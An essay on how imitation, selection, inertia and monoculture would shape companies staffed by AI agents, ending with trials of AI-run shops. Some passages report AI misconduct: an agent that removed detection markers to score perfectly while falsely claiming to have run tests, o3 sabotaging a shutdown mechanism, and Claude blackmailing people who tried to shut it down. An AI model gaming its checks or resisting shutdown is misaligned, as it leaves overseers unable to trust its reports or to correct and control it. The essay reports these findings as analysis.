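This is easiest to see when practices are independent. Suppose a leader has 60 good practices out of 100 and a follower has 50, chosen at random. A follower that copies the leader perfectly ends up with 60 and can't improve by copying it again. If the follower instead copies each practice with a probability of one-half, it averages only 55. But it keeps some good practices that the leader lacks, and in about 6% of cases it ends up with more than 60. In an industry of 200 such followers, about 12 would overtake the leader in one round,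 and the others could then copy from the best of these. Imperfect copying therefore helps the industry only if firms can recognize the few good results and build on them.

The benefit also depends on who can copy whom. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen, Yi and Lee, 2019) simulated 200 firms using the same rule of copying part of the best firm. Each firm had 100 practices and copied about 30% of its target's practices per period without knowing which were good. The practices came in sets of five that improved performance only if all five were right. Imitation spread good practices but also eliminated some, because a good practice disappeared from a group of firms once the last firm using it had replaced it with a copied one.

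They compared this rule with benchmarking, in which a firm copies whatever most of the better firms have in common. When all firms faced the same conditions, benchmarking usually did worse, because a good practice that only a minority of the better firms used was unlikely to be copied. When conditions differed between groups of firms, benchmarking did better, because copying the single best firm could bring in practices suited to different conditions. For example, a branch on a windy island might do badly if it copied the most profitable branch and that branch was in a sheltered bay.

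A lasting leader can also narrow what others learn. *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) describes a simulation in which firms paid most attention to the best performer. When the lead changed hands, they saw a variety of practices, but when one firm stayed ahead for a long time, they mostly copied it. If exact copying gave one company a lasting lead, its rivals might become more alike even though they copied it badly.

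Csaszar and Siggelkow studied how many practices a firm should copy by simulating five firms that each made 12 choices. A firm improved one choice at a time until it was stuck, copied a set number of choices from the best firm, and then started improving again. When few choices interacted and firms faced identical conditions, firms that copied more did better over ten periods. Over 100 periods, firms gained most of the benefit by copying just one or two choices each time, since this was enough to get them unstuck and let them reach a better combination of choices. When choices interacted, the amount of copying that was best for similar firms in the long run could be the worst in the short run. How much a branch should copy therefore depends on how soon it needs results.

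The speed of communication involves a similar trade-off. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated a network of problem solvers in which the less successful copied the more successful. On complex problems, networks that passed on information faster did better at first and worse in the end. If all of a company's 100 branches see each other's results every day, they may all adopt the first fairly good method that anyone finds. If each branch sees only its two neighbours' results, some have time to develop a method that starts off worse but ends up better.

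This result depends on the problem being hard enough to have many fairly good solutions, and on people copying whoever is ahead instead of continuing to explore. *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation* describes the evidence from real groups as mixed, so slow communication may not help real people as much as it helps simulated ones. AI workers could pass on a discovery in seconds, but their owner could delay the news if she wanted branches to work independently for a while.

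### When errors destroy what selection has gained

More variation is not always better. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be if selection is to preserve a sequence of molecular building blocks, as in RNA. Let s be the factor by which the best sequence outgrows the others, q the chance of copying one building block correctly, and L the number of building blocks. The best sequence persists only if

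s × q^L > 1

This is the same condition as in the bakery example, where a practice with an advantage of 1.2 survives only if fewer than one shop in six loses it per cycle. Eigen's version also accounts for length. With an advantage of 1.2 and a 1% chance of error in each element, selection can preserve at most 18 elements. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the limit to 182. At a 1% error rate, a practice with 50 essential details is copied correctly only 61% of the time, so it needs an advantage of more than 1.65 to survive. When errors exceed this limit, called the error threshold, the population may keep growing, but the best version disappears and leaves a mixture of faulty ones.

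In the formula, any error eliminates the whole advantage, and the formula leaves out the rare errors that undo earlier ones. The first assumption is too harsh for most businesses, since a bakery that gets one of 50 details wrong may keep most of the extra profit.

Organizations also differ from molecules in ways that matter more. A manager can choose a change because she has reason to expect it to help, while errors in copying RNA occur without regard to their effects. She can also look for faults and repair them, as Intel's engineers did when they traced bad chips to a typing error. And a company can keep the original and have every new branch copy it. If copying is 95% accurate, each branch then has a 95% chance of getting the practice intact. If each branch copied the previous one instead, the chance would fall to 60% after ten rounds.

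Companies with human staff can do this only while the first branch stays the same. Its people leave, forget things and pick up new habits, so after a few years the branch may no longer closely resemble what it was. A saved AI worker does not change in storage, but the company may be unable to use it if the provider retires its model.

### Testing variants beside a stable copy

With human staff, a practice changes as it spreads, because each new group learns it slightly differently. An owner who wants more variety therefore has to accept more mistakes. AI staff would let her add variety without accepting more copying mistakes. If the ferry company had grown to serve a dozen islands, for example, its owner could save the booking worker's instructions and memory as version 1, run version 1 on nine of the islands, and run labelled variants on the other three, each with one known change. If a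 variant did worse, she could restore version 1 the same day. Software could also generate the variants automatically.

She could also try bolder variants than a manager who has to keep whatever results. March's second model compares organizations competing to come first, whose performance varies around an average. A higher average always helps against a single rival, but the spread matters more as the number of rivals grows. Suppose ordinary firms score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and a more standardized firm scores 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardized firm beats a single ordinary rival about 67% of the time. But the best of 100 ordinary rivals scores about 2.5, which an ordinary firm reaches about once in 160 attempts and the standardized firm about once in 30,000. An owner who tests 100 variants and copies only the best is choosing from such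 extremes, so she should prefer variants whose results are hard to predict, provided that failures do little damage.

Failures can be expensive, and small improvements are hard to detect. If the profits of similar branches have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, a company needs about 250 branches with a change and 250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement at the 5% significance level. If half of the variance comes from differences among the staff, using identical AI workers reduces each group to about 125. That would greatly help a chain with thousands of shops, but the ferry company would have far too few branches even if it served a dozen islands. It could still compare ways of answering emails, because it gets hundreds of them, though the main effect of a polite answer may not appear until the passenger decides whether to book again next summer.

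Changes that depend on each other are harder to test. A company that tested small boats on one island and an hourly timetable on another would see both fail, and might reject the pair of changes that would have raised profits from £60,000 to £80,000. Ten possible changes give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. The company can avoid testing each combination separately by assigning changes to branches at random and estimating many effects from the same data. But detecting that two changes work better together takes about four times as many branches as detecting an equally large effect of one change. Exact copies don't reduce the number of combinations, so a person or an AI worker still has to guess which ones are worth trying.

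Some variants can't run beside the original. The company can't promise full refunds on one island and refuse them on another without passengers noticing, and a bank may insist that the company keep one set of accounts. Other variants work only while they are rare. If one branch answers hotel owners first and wins their bookings from the branch on the next island, its profits rise during the trial, but the gain disappears when every branch does the same.

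## Would organizations built on the same few AI models differ enough to be selected?

The ferry owner can create variety inside her own company by testing labelled variants. But selection among companies depends on differences between rivals, which may shrink if they all rent the same few models.

### Perfect copies do not evolve

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives an extreme case, a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. Suppose its designers encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. A machine with a badly made arm still passes on the original instructions, so its offspring have good arms. The machines may multiply into huge numbers, but selection has no inherited differences to act on.

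Yudkowsky considers one exception, a fault that reproduces itself because a faulty arm builds more faulty arms. If the fault happened to let these machines copy themselves in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, they would still need about a hundred million generations, or 3,200 years, to double in number relative to the others, and they would run out of atoms long before then.

If a hundred ferry companies had identical AI workers, instructions and conditions, the most profitable one would be ahead only by luck. Real companies would write their own instructions and serve different islands, but how much they differed would also depend on whether the models they rented made the same mistakes and produced the same ideas.

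### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they looked at cases where both models were wrong, because good models will naturally agree on right answers.

| Test | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
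|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that competition to build better models may also make them more alike.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked its interviewees independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, though, in which case good independent recruiters would have rejected them too.

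Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that measured similarity depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Two unrelated models may both fail a question because it is hard. When the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement on the same two leaderboards disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

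But this adjustment can also hide similarity. The researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed only those, but the similarity reappeared once they added other companies' models.

Selection depends more on whether rivals make the same decisions than on why they do. If every available model misjudges the same kind of refund request, ferry companies that use these models will all lose money on it, whether the request is hard to judge or the models share a blind spot. The cause matters more to an owner who wants to do better than her rivals, because she could avoid the blind spot by hiring a person, but a person might find a hard request just as hard.

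### Do they have the same ideas and expectations?

Many business tasks have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a description of an iPhone case, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using numerical representations of their meaning, with 1 as the highest similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

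These figures overstate how similar the ideas were. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers that gave clearly different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, partly because the answers shared a topic and format. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remained after allowing for this overlap.

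In the later study, 80% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river, but the models also produced dozens of rarer comparisons. Changing the prompt made their answers more varied. Neither study collected answers from people, so we don't know whether 50 people would have been more original.

Rival organizations may also make similar forecasts, even if they use different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This measure can overstate how much the models share mistakes, because two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70% chance have identical errors whether or not it happens. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

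A prediction market gives clearer evidence about copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model provided only as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone.

### Do AI managers choose the same strategies?

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had leading models choose between opposing strategies in thousands of simulations. The models almost always chose the fashionable option. For example, they recommended making a product distinctive rather than competing on price, whatever the company's situation. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced this bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.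 If every ferry company followed such advice, there might be none trying to offer the lowest fares.

Models differ more when they have to choose amounts. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, gave five models 13 scenarios in which a chief executive moves money between business units. In one scenario, a company had a promising new unit but only 8.2 months of cash, and the models moved between 6% and 21% of its resources. In another, the market for a unit had suddenly shrunk, and they moved between 3% and 22%.

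The models also shared a weakness, excessive caution, which was the most common fault and appeared in 21 of the 65 plans. Most of the models were small, and each attempted each scenario only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. The researchers scored the plans by their own rules rather than by profits.

No model was best in both cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored worst in both, moving too much in the first and too little in the second. Qwen-Plus was too cautious in the first case but did best in the second. Selection requires a trait to keep helping over many rounds, so a company that won once with a bold model might lose the next time with it.

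### Why rivals might all choose the same model

Firms that would benefit from variety may each have a reason to give it up. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves this for two firms that hire one person each. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewer or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

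In a simplified example with invented numbers, only one of three candidates is good. An interviewer ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 58% of the time. Otherwise, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
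|---|---|---|
| Its own interviewer | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| The algorithm | 46.1% | 39.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 39.5% chance of hiring the best candidate, lower than the 40.6% they had with separate interviewers. If the algorithm wrongly ranks someone else first, the firm that hires second has no independent assessment to correct the mistake.

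Selection would not restore the variety, because a firm that went back to its own interviewer would do worse and tend to lose ground to its rival. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in a simulation of people doing creative work. People who let AI produce most of the work beat those who only asked it for suggestions. But a population that relied on AI this heavily had less varied results, and after 18 generations of learning it fell behind one that used AI for suggestions.

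The loss from a shared model may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the loss is limited in models like Kleinberg and Raghavan's, and in the example it is only about one percentage point per firm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that one shared algorithm could combine many independent estimates, and so match or beat a collection of separate algorithms. Such an algorithm would solve the accuracy problem but not the lack of variation, because all the firms would still get the same ranking.

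### What can still differ

Companies that rent the same model can still give it different goals. One ferry owner may want to grow as fast as possible, while another wants a steady income and never to strand a passenger. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) explains that a pricing agent gets its objective from its prompt, memory and market information. Each owner can therefore set her own agent's objective. The companies may also have different records of past sailings and divide the work among their AI workers differently.

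Such differences can have large effects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept a language model fixed and let a coding agent rewrite the software around it, including its tools and working methods. Their program repeated four steps:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model read the records of tasks the parent had failed and proposed one improvement.
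3. The parent edited a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The program tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks in a test of real software repairs. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% with the same underlying model. It had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it tried several solutions and chose among them. When the researchers switched to other models, the improved software still did better than the original. A company might therefore keep much of what it had learned when its provider changed the model.

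Keeping weaker agents in the archive was important because some of them had better descendants. When the program always built on the newest agent instead, it made much less progress. Keeping some variety also helped in March's simulations, but here software supplied the variety.

The loop depends on a quick automatic score. A computer can run and check a programmer's solution within minutes, but a full run of the loop still took about two weeks. In a related experiment on agents that falsely claimed to have run tests, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect those claims. A company that scored its booking worker on passengers' ratings might likewise end up with a worker that raised its ratings by giving everybody a refund.

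Some business decisions can be scored in a simulator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that generated rules for assigning jobs to computers and tested them in a simulator built from records of past workloads. One rule recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Most markets have no such simulator, and a ferry company that changes its timetable may have to wait until the next summer for a reliable result.

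Automated search could also make rivals more alike. If they all used the same model to suggest changes and the same public test to score them, they might find the same improvements. They would be more likely to diverge if each tested changes on its own customers.

### Which differences selection can use

Companies may differ in many ways that have no effect on their success. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), models given the same pricing task kept very different notes. GPT-5.3 grouped customers into four portfolios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote briefly about the customers it was still losing. Selection can act on this difference only if one way of keeping notes leads to better prices.

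Suppose there are a hundred ferry companies. Warning passengers early about bad weather gives a company the same advantage the afternoon batch gave the bakeries, and how it signs its emails makes no difference. If copying is perfect, the shares change as follows.

| Variation among the companies | Share at the start | Share after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Little: two companies warn passengers early | 2% | 2.4% |
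| Much, but unrelated to success: half sign emails with a first name | 50% | 50% |
| Much, and it affects success: half warn passengers early | 50% | 54.5% |

Only the companies in the last row are under strong selection. An industry whose companies all rent the same model could fall in the first row if the model gave them all the same advice about warnings. It would fall in the second if the companies differed only in the random wording of their emails, however varied those emails looked. An owner would therefore learn more from her rivals' results if they tried different prices, timetables and ways of dealing with passengers.

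### One flaw in every copy

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare relying on one algorithm to planting a single crop, which a single disease can destroy. A flaw in one base model or dataset can spread to everything built on it (*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, 2025).

Suppose each of 20 ferry companies has a 5% chance per year of a serious failure in its AI booking worker, so that on average one company a year has a failure. If the failures are independent, the other 19 can nearly always take its passengers, and selection favours companies with more reliable workers. If all 20 companies have the same flaw and the same event triggers it, each still fails once every 20 years on average, but they all fail at once and passengers have no other company to use. Trading firms with similar strategies lost money at the same time in August 2007.

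Selection does little to remove a flaw that every company shares. If the flaw costs each company 10% of its profits, none gains on the others, and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. If two models were in use, half of the companies might avoid the flaw, and the others could trace the problem to their model by comparing results. They could then switch models without having to close. The provider could also repair the flaw in every copy within days, which a farmer can't do for a diseased crop, but someone would first have to notice it.

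## Would AI staff make organizations quicker to found, change and close?

An industry can get rid of a bad practice if existing companies change or new companies replace them. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that established organizations rarely change their core features successfully. In Hannan's summary, this makes selection "a prime motor of population change". AI staff might weaken this argument by making existing companies easier to change, or strengthen selection by making new ones easier to found.

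### Why reliable organizations resist change

Hannan and Freeman do not put inertia down to laziness or bad management. They derive it from what outsiders want:

1. Customers, investors and authorities prefer organizations that are reliable, so that quality and timing vary little, and accountable, so that they can show how they reached a decision and spent the money.
2. An organization can manage this only if its structure is reproducible, meaning much the same tomorrow as today.
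3. It becomes reproducible by standardizing its routines and by getting its members to take them for granted.
4. Standard routines and settled expectations make people resist change.
5. Unreliable organizations fail more often, so the survivors are mostly organizations that resist change.

Kelly and Amburgey (1991) illustrate accountability with health care, where a provider must be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. A hospital that reorganized its wards every month might treat patients well but would struggle to show that its doctors had done so.

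The argument applies mainly to an organization's core features, which are its goals, lines of authority, main technology and choice of market. Hannan and Freeman thought that when the future is very uncertain, attempts to adapt these features are "essentially random with respect to future value". Since change also uses up resources, organizations that attempt it should fail more often on average.

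They also used the argument to explain the liability of newness, the tendency of young organizations to fail more often than old ones. Arthur Stinchcombe, who coined the term in 1965, pointed out that people in a new organization have to learn new roles, rely on strangers and win customers who have no reason to trust them. Routines become more reproducible with age, so the risk falls. A core change undoes some of this progress. If a passenger ferry company switches to freight, its crews have to learn new work, and its record with passengers does little to win the trust of hauliers.

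Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new company has a 20% risk of failing in its first year, 15% in its second, 10% in its third and 5% a year after that. An established ferry company is losing passengers to a new bridge, so its risk is 15% a year if it carries on. If it switches to freight, it has the risks of a new company. Its chance of surviving two years is 68% if it switches and 72% if it doesn't. Over four years, switching gives it the better chance, 58% against 52%. Barnett and Carroll (1995), in *Modeling Internal Organizational Change*, distinguish the process of change from its content. Here the process raises the risk of failure at first, but the content lowers it later, because freight is a better business than passengers.

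### How strong is the evidence?

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested these ideas in 1993 on 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper changed, its risk of failing rose immediately and then declined, as expected if change makes an organization partly new again. The newspaper also became more likely to make another change of the same type, and this effect faded too.

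But newspapers that were already in trouble may have been the most likely to change. *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) explains that the opposite bias can also occur. Suppose a successful company earns £100,000 a year for five years, expands its product line, and then earns £90,000 a year for five years. A weaker company earns £50,000 a year throughout and never changes. The average annual profit is £90,000 in the years after the change and about £67,000 across the two companies' other years. Comparing these averages makes it look as if the change raised annual profit by about £23,000, when it lowered the successful company's profit by £10,000.

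Their remedy is to compare each company with itself before and after the change. They tried this on several sets of data, including one on 1,380 new firms in and around Munich, and got dramatically different results from the usual method. The remedy works for studying repeated changes but not survival, because an organization fails only once. Beck and colleagues suspect that one change appears to cause the next only because some organizations are always more inclined to change than others.

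Other studies have found both harm and benefit to organizations from change in the short term, and Barnett and Carroll called the evidence "fragmentary and occasionally contradictory". Core changes are probably often risky at first, but nobody knows how risky they are in general.

### AI staff could be easier to change

Much of the process risk arises because people have to unlearn old habits, and some will fight a change that threatens their jobs. The owner of a company staffed by AI workers could try the new arrangement on a copy of the team, give all the workers new instructions overnight, and go back to the old version if the change failed. If this removed half of the extra risk of switching to freight, the ferry company would have a 79% chance of surviving two years and a 69% chance of surviving four. It would then do better by switching even in the first year.

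Organizations with AI staff might also have fewer managers to persuade. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI leads to flatter hierarchies, with more workers under each manager. However, this result comes from the model's assumptions about costs, not from observations of real companies.

Hannan and Freeman argue that the same habits that make people reliable also make them resist change. AI workers can be reliable without being hard to change, because an owner can make a thousand exact copies of a worker and still edit its instructions in a minute.

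But customers and authorities would still reward reliability. If the ferry company's insurer, its bank and the harbour authority have each tested and approved version 1 of the booking worker, the owner has a good reason to keep it, even if she has thought of an improvement. She may have more reason for caution than a manager of people, because a bad instruction could reach every branch on the same day. The inertia would then come from approvals and contracts, and exact copying would strengthen it because outsiders could easily insist on the exact version they tested.

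Software adds further ties. The worker may depend on one provider's model, and other companies' programs may accept its messages only in a particular format. Changing one thing then means changing others. If each change leads on average to 0.8 further changes, the company makes five changes in all. Human staff who need three months for each would take 15 months to make them one after another. AI staff might make four of them in a week each, but if the fifth needs a new contract that takes three months to negotiate, the reorganization still takes about four months. The provider may also force a change at a bad time by retiring the model.

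*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) proves in a formal model that selection raises the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations. The effect is stronger when organizations are intricate, so that one change requires many others, and opaque, so that managers can't see in advance how far a change will spread. AI-staffed organizations could be both, since they would link many programs and rely on models whose workings nobody fully understands. But the proof assumes that no new organizations enter the population. If new companies are cheap to found, they may keep bringing in designs that the survivors are too inert to adopt.

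How fast an organization needs to change also depends on how fast its environment changes. If AI staff let a ferry company reorganize five times as fast, but its rivals and customers change ten times as fast, the company has become more inert relative to its environment.

### Changing a company or replacing it

A practice can spread without selection if existing companies adopt it, as in the bakery example. AI staff would therefore make selection less important if they mostly helped existing companies to change, and more important if founding a company became much easier while changing an old one stayed hard.

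New companies may be more willing than established ones to use AI staff. In the model by Banerjee and Singh, a company replaces a person with an AI system when the AI system is cheaper, counting the expected cost of errors, broken rules and damage to the company's reputation. Suppose a well-known company has a booking clerk who costs £3,000 a month and makes mistakes that cost another £100. An AI worker would cost £500 a month to run, but its mistakes would cost the company £3,000 in lost business. The company keeps its clerk, because £3,100 is less than £3,500. A new company with little reputation to lose might expect the AI worker's mistakes to cost only £300, so it would choose the AI worker at £800. If the expected cost of mistakes at the well-known company later fell below £2,600, it would have reason to replace all such clerks at once.

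An owner could also keep her company's name, licences and bank account but replace everyone who works there with copies of a better company's AI staff. The legal organization would survive, but nearly all its routines would be new. Someone who counted only closures and foundings would miss this, although it would spread the better company's practices just as opening a new branch would.

### What founding a company still requires

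Besides finding staff, a new company has to register, open a bank account, raise capital, and often get licences and insurance. It can usually work on several of these at once, so the slowest one determines when it can open. The times below are invented.

| Requirement | Ferry company | Online translation agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hire and train human staff | 6 months | 6 months |
| Register and open a bank account | 1 month | 1 month |
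| Raise money and buy equipment | 9 months | 2 weeks |
| Get licences | 4 months | None needed |
| **Opens with human staff after** | **9 months** | **6 months** |
| **Opens with AI staff after** | **9 months** | **1 month** |

AI staff don't help the ferry company open sooner, because it still has to wait for its boat, though they may lower its costs and so help it raise the money. The translation agency opens in a sixth of the time with AI staff. We should therefore expect AI staff to speed up founding most in businesses that need little equipment and no permission.

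Some of the liability of newness would also remain. Copied AI workers would already know their roles and have worked with each other's originals, which solves two of the problems Stinchcombe described, but they wouldn't bring customers who trust the new company. Limited liability protects an owner from losing more than she put into a company, so lenders may ask her to guarantee its debts herself. Her guarantee wouldn't be worth ten times as much if she founded ten companies.

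### Companies without human members

It may be possible to found a company that no person owns or runs. The law professor Bayern (2016) argued that American statutes "appear to permit" this through the limited liability company, or LLC, whose founders have great freedom to decide how it is governed. His method has three main steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
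3. The person leaves, so that the company has no members but can still own property and make contracts.

Many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, or 180 in New York, but Bayern (2019), writing for the University of Oxford's law faculty, treats the 90-day rule as a default that the operating agreement can change. He adds that requiring one human member wouldn't achieve much, since a contract could forbid that person to change the agreement. Even thousands of members would make little difference if they could act only unanimously. Because states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, one permissive state might be enough to let such companies operate in others.

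Critics replied that courts would find some way to block such companies, because the companies are too far outside legal experience, because judges will fear robots taking over, or because the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects these objections, but his case rests on a reading of statutes that a legislature could rewrite. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers how online services such as file storage might run themselves by fixed rules, and extends the question to German, Swiss and British law. These arguments date from the 2010s, so a founder would need to check current law before relying on them.

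Some states have also written laws for organizations that use software to govern themselves. Tennessee gave limited liability to decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members manage digital assets together through a blockchain, according to the National Law Review. These organizations normally have human members, so such laws do not settle whether a company can operate without them.

LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. He thought software could lawfully control most forms of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. Governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register. A company can also move to another legal system if its own becomes stricter, and places that compete to register companies have little reason to be strict. He expected companies run by software to do best at first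 in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people would be greatest. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objected that corporations already do much of what LoPucki feared, and that governments seem unwilling to punish the people in charge.

Being able to form a company without members doesn't matter much for selection, because an owner who wants a hundred AI-staffed offshoots can own them all. Having no members could slow a company down, since banks usually want to know which people own or control a customer. Memberless companies would matter more if AI managers began to found offshoots without any person's agreement.

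### Closing, and failing to close

Selection also depends on weak companies giving up their customers, capital and premises. If an unprofitable ferry company holds the only berth in the harbour, a better company can't use that berth, however quickly it could staff a boat.

AI staff would make an organization easier to close in some respects. Its owner would owe no redundancy pay and would not have to dismiss people she had known for years. She could also save the AI workers' instructions and memory and restart them if conditions improved, whereas a human team would soon take other jobs. Since closing would be less final, she might do it sooner.

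But AI staff would also make it cheaper to keep a failing company open. Suppose a company has £60,000 in savings and loses £20,000 a month, mostly on office wages. It has to close after three months. If AI staff reduced the loss to £2,000 a month, it could last two and a half years, and its owner might keep it open in the hope that things would improve.

This could weaken selection a good deal. Suppose half of a hundred companies have a better practice and no new companies open. If ten of the weaker fifty close during a selection cycle, the share with the better practice rises from 50% to 55.6%. If cheap AI staff keep eight of those ten open, it rises only to 51%. The number of surviving companies can overstate the harm, though, because a company that survives with two passengers a day does little harm unless it holds a berth or a licence that others need. Extra time can also save a company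 that was only unlucky, or one whose new practice takes a year to show results.

AI managers might not cooperate when owners try to close a business. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people who seemed to be trying to shut it down. These were tests of 2025 models, not attempts to close a real business, but they give owners a reason to keep control of the bank account and the computers. An LLC without members would have no owner to do this, so if it earned enough to pay for its computing, it might stay open until a creditor, a court or the company that supplied its model stopped it.

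## What have businesses run by AI agents shown so far?

Since 2025, AI agents have managed several small real businesses. Most have lost money, and people have done much of the work. The table lists the main trials.

| Business | Model | Work done by people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase (about a month in 2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocking and wholesale supply | Lost nearly 20% of its value |
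| Office shops, second phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Deliveries, restocking, getting the agents out of bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (from April 2026) | Claude | Work on the shop floor, permits, staff matters | $100,000 down to $60,000 by September |
| Andon Café, Stockholm (from April 2026) | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | Making and serving food, technical help | 300,000 kronor down to 18,486 by June |

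### The office shop

The first two trials were part of Project Vend, which the AI company Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to manage. The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for paying. An agent nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

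Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced it would end discount codes, then started offering them again within days. Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge* puts the loss at nearly 20% of the shop's value.

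Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the agent had a newer model and better tools. The agent could now always see what an item had cost, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the most useful changes and compares them to institutional memory. An owner can give a simple routine like this to every copy of a worker by editing the copies' instructions.

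Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. If the ferry owner had a copy of her booking worker supervise the original, the copy might likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself.

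It is hard to say what made the shop profitable, because the new model, instructions, tools and roles arrived together, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, however, tested both versions of the system in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Copying the agent to a new office didn't guarantee similar results, because the new customers could be much harder to deal with.

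During the second phase, Claudius also opened machines in New York and London. This is the closest any of these trials came to replication, but Anthropic published only the combined profits for all locations, so we can't tell whether the new machines did as well as the original. The business expanded because employees in other offices felt left out, not because it had succeeded. Anthropic admits that it could not yet reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

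By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven vending machines and had tried six language models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' total sales at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, before costs.

### A shop and a café open to the public

The later businesses had to pay rent and wages and attract strangers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease for Andon Market at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna hired two people and chose to stock candles, games and books. Soon after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely.

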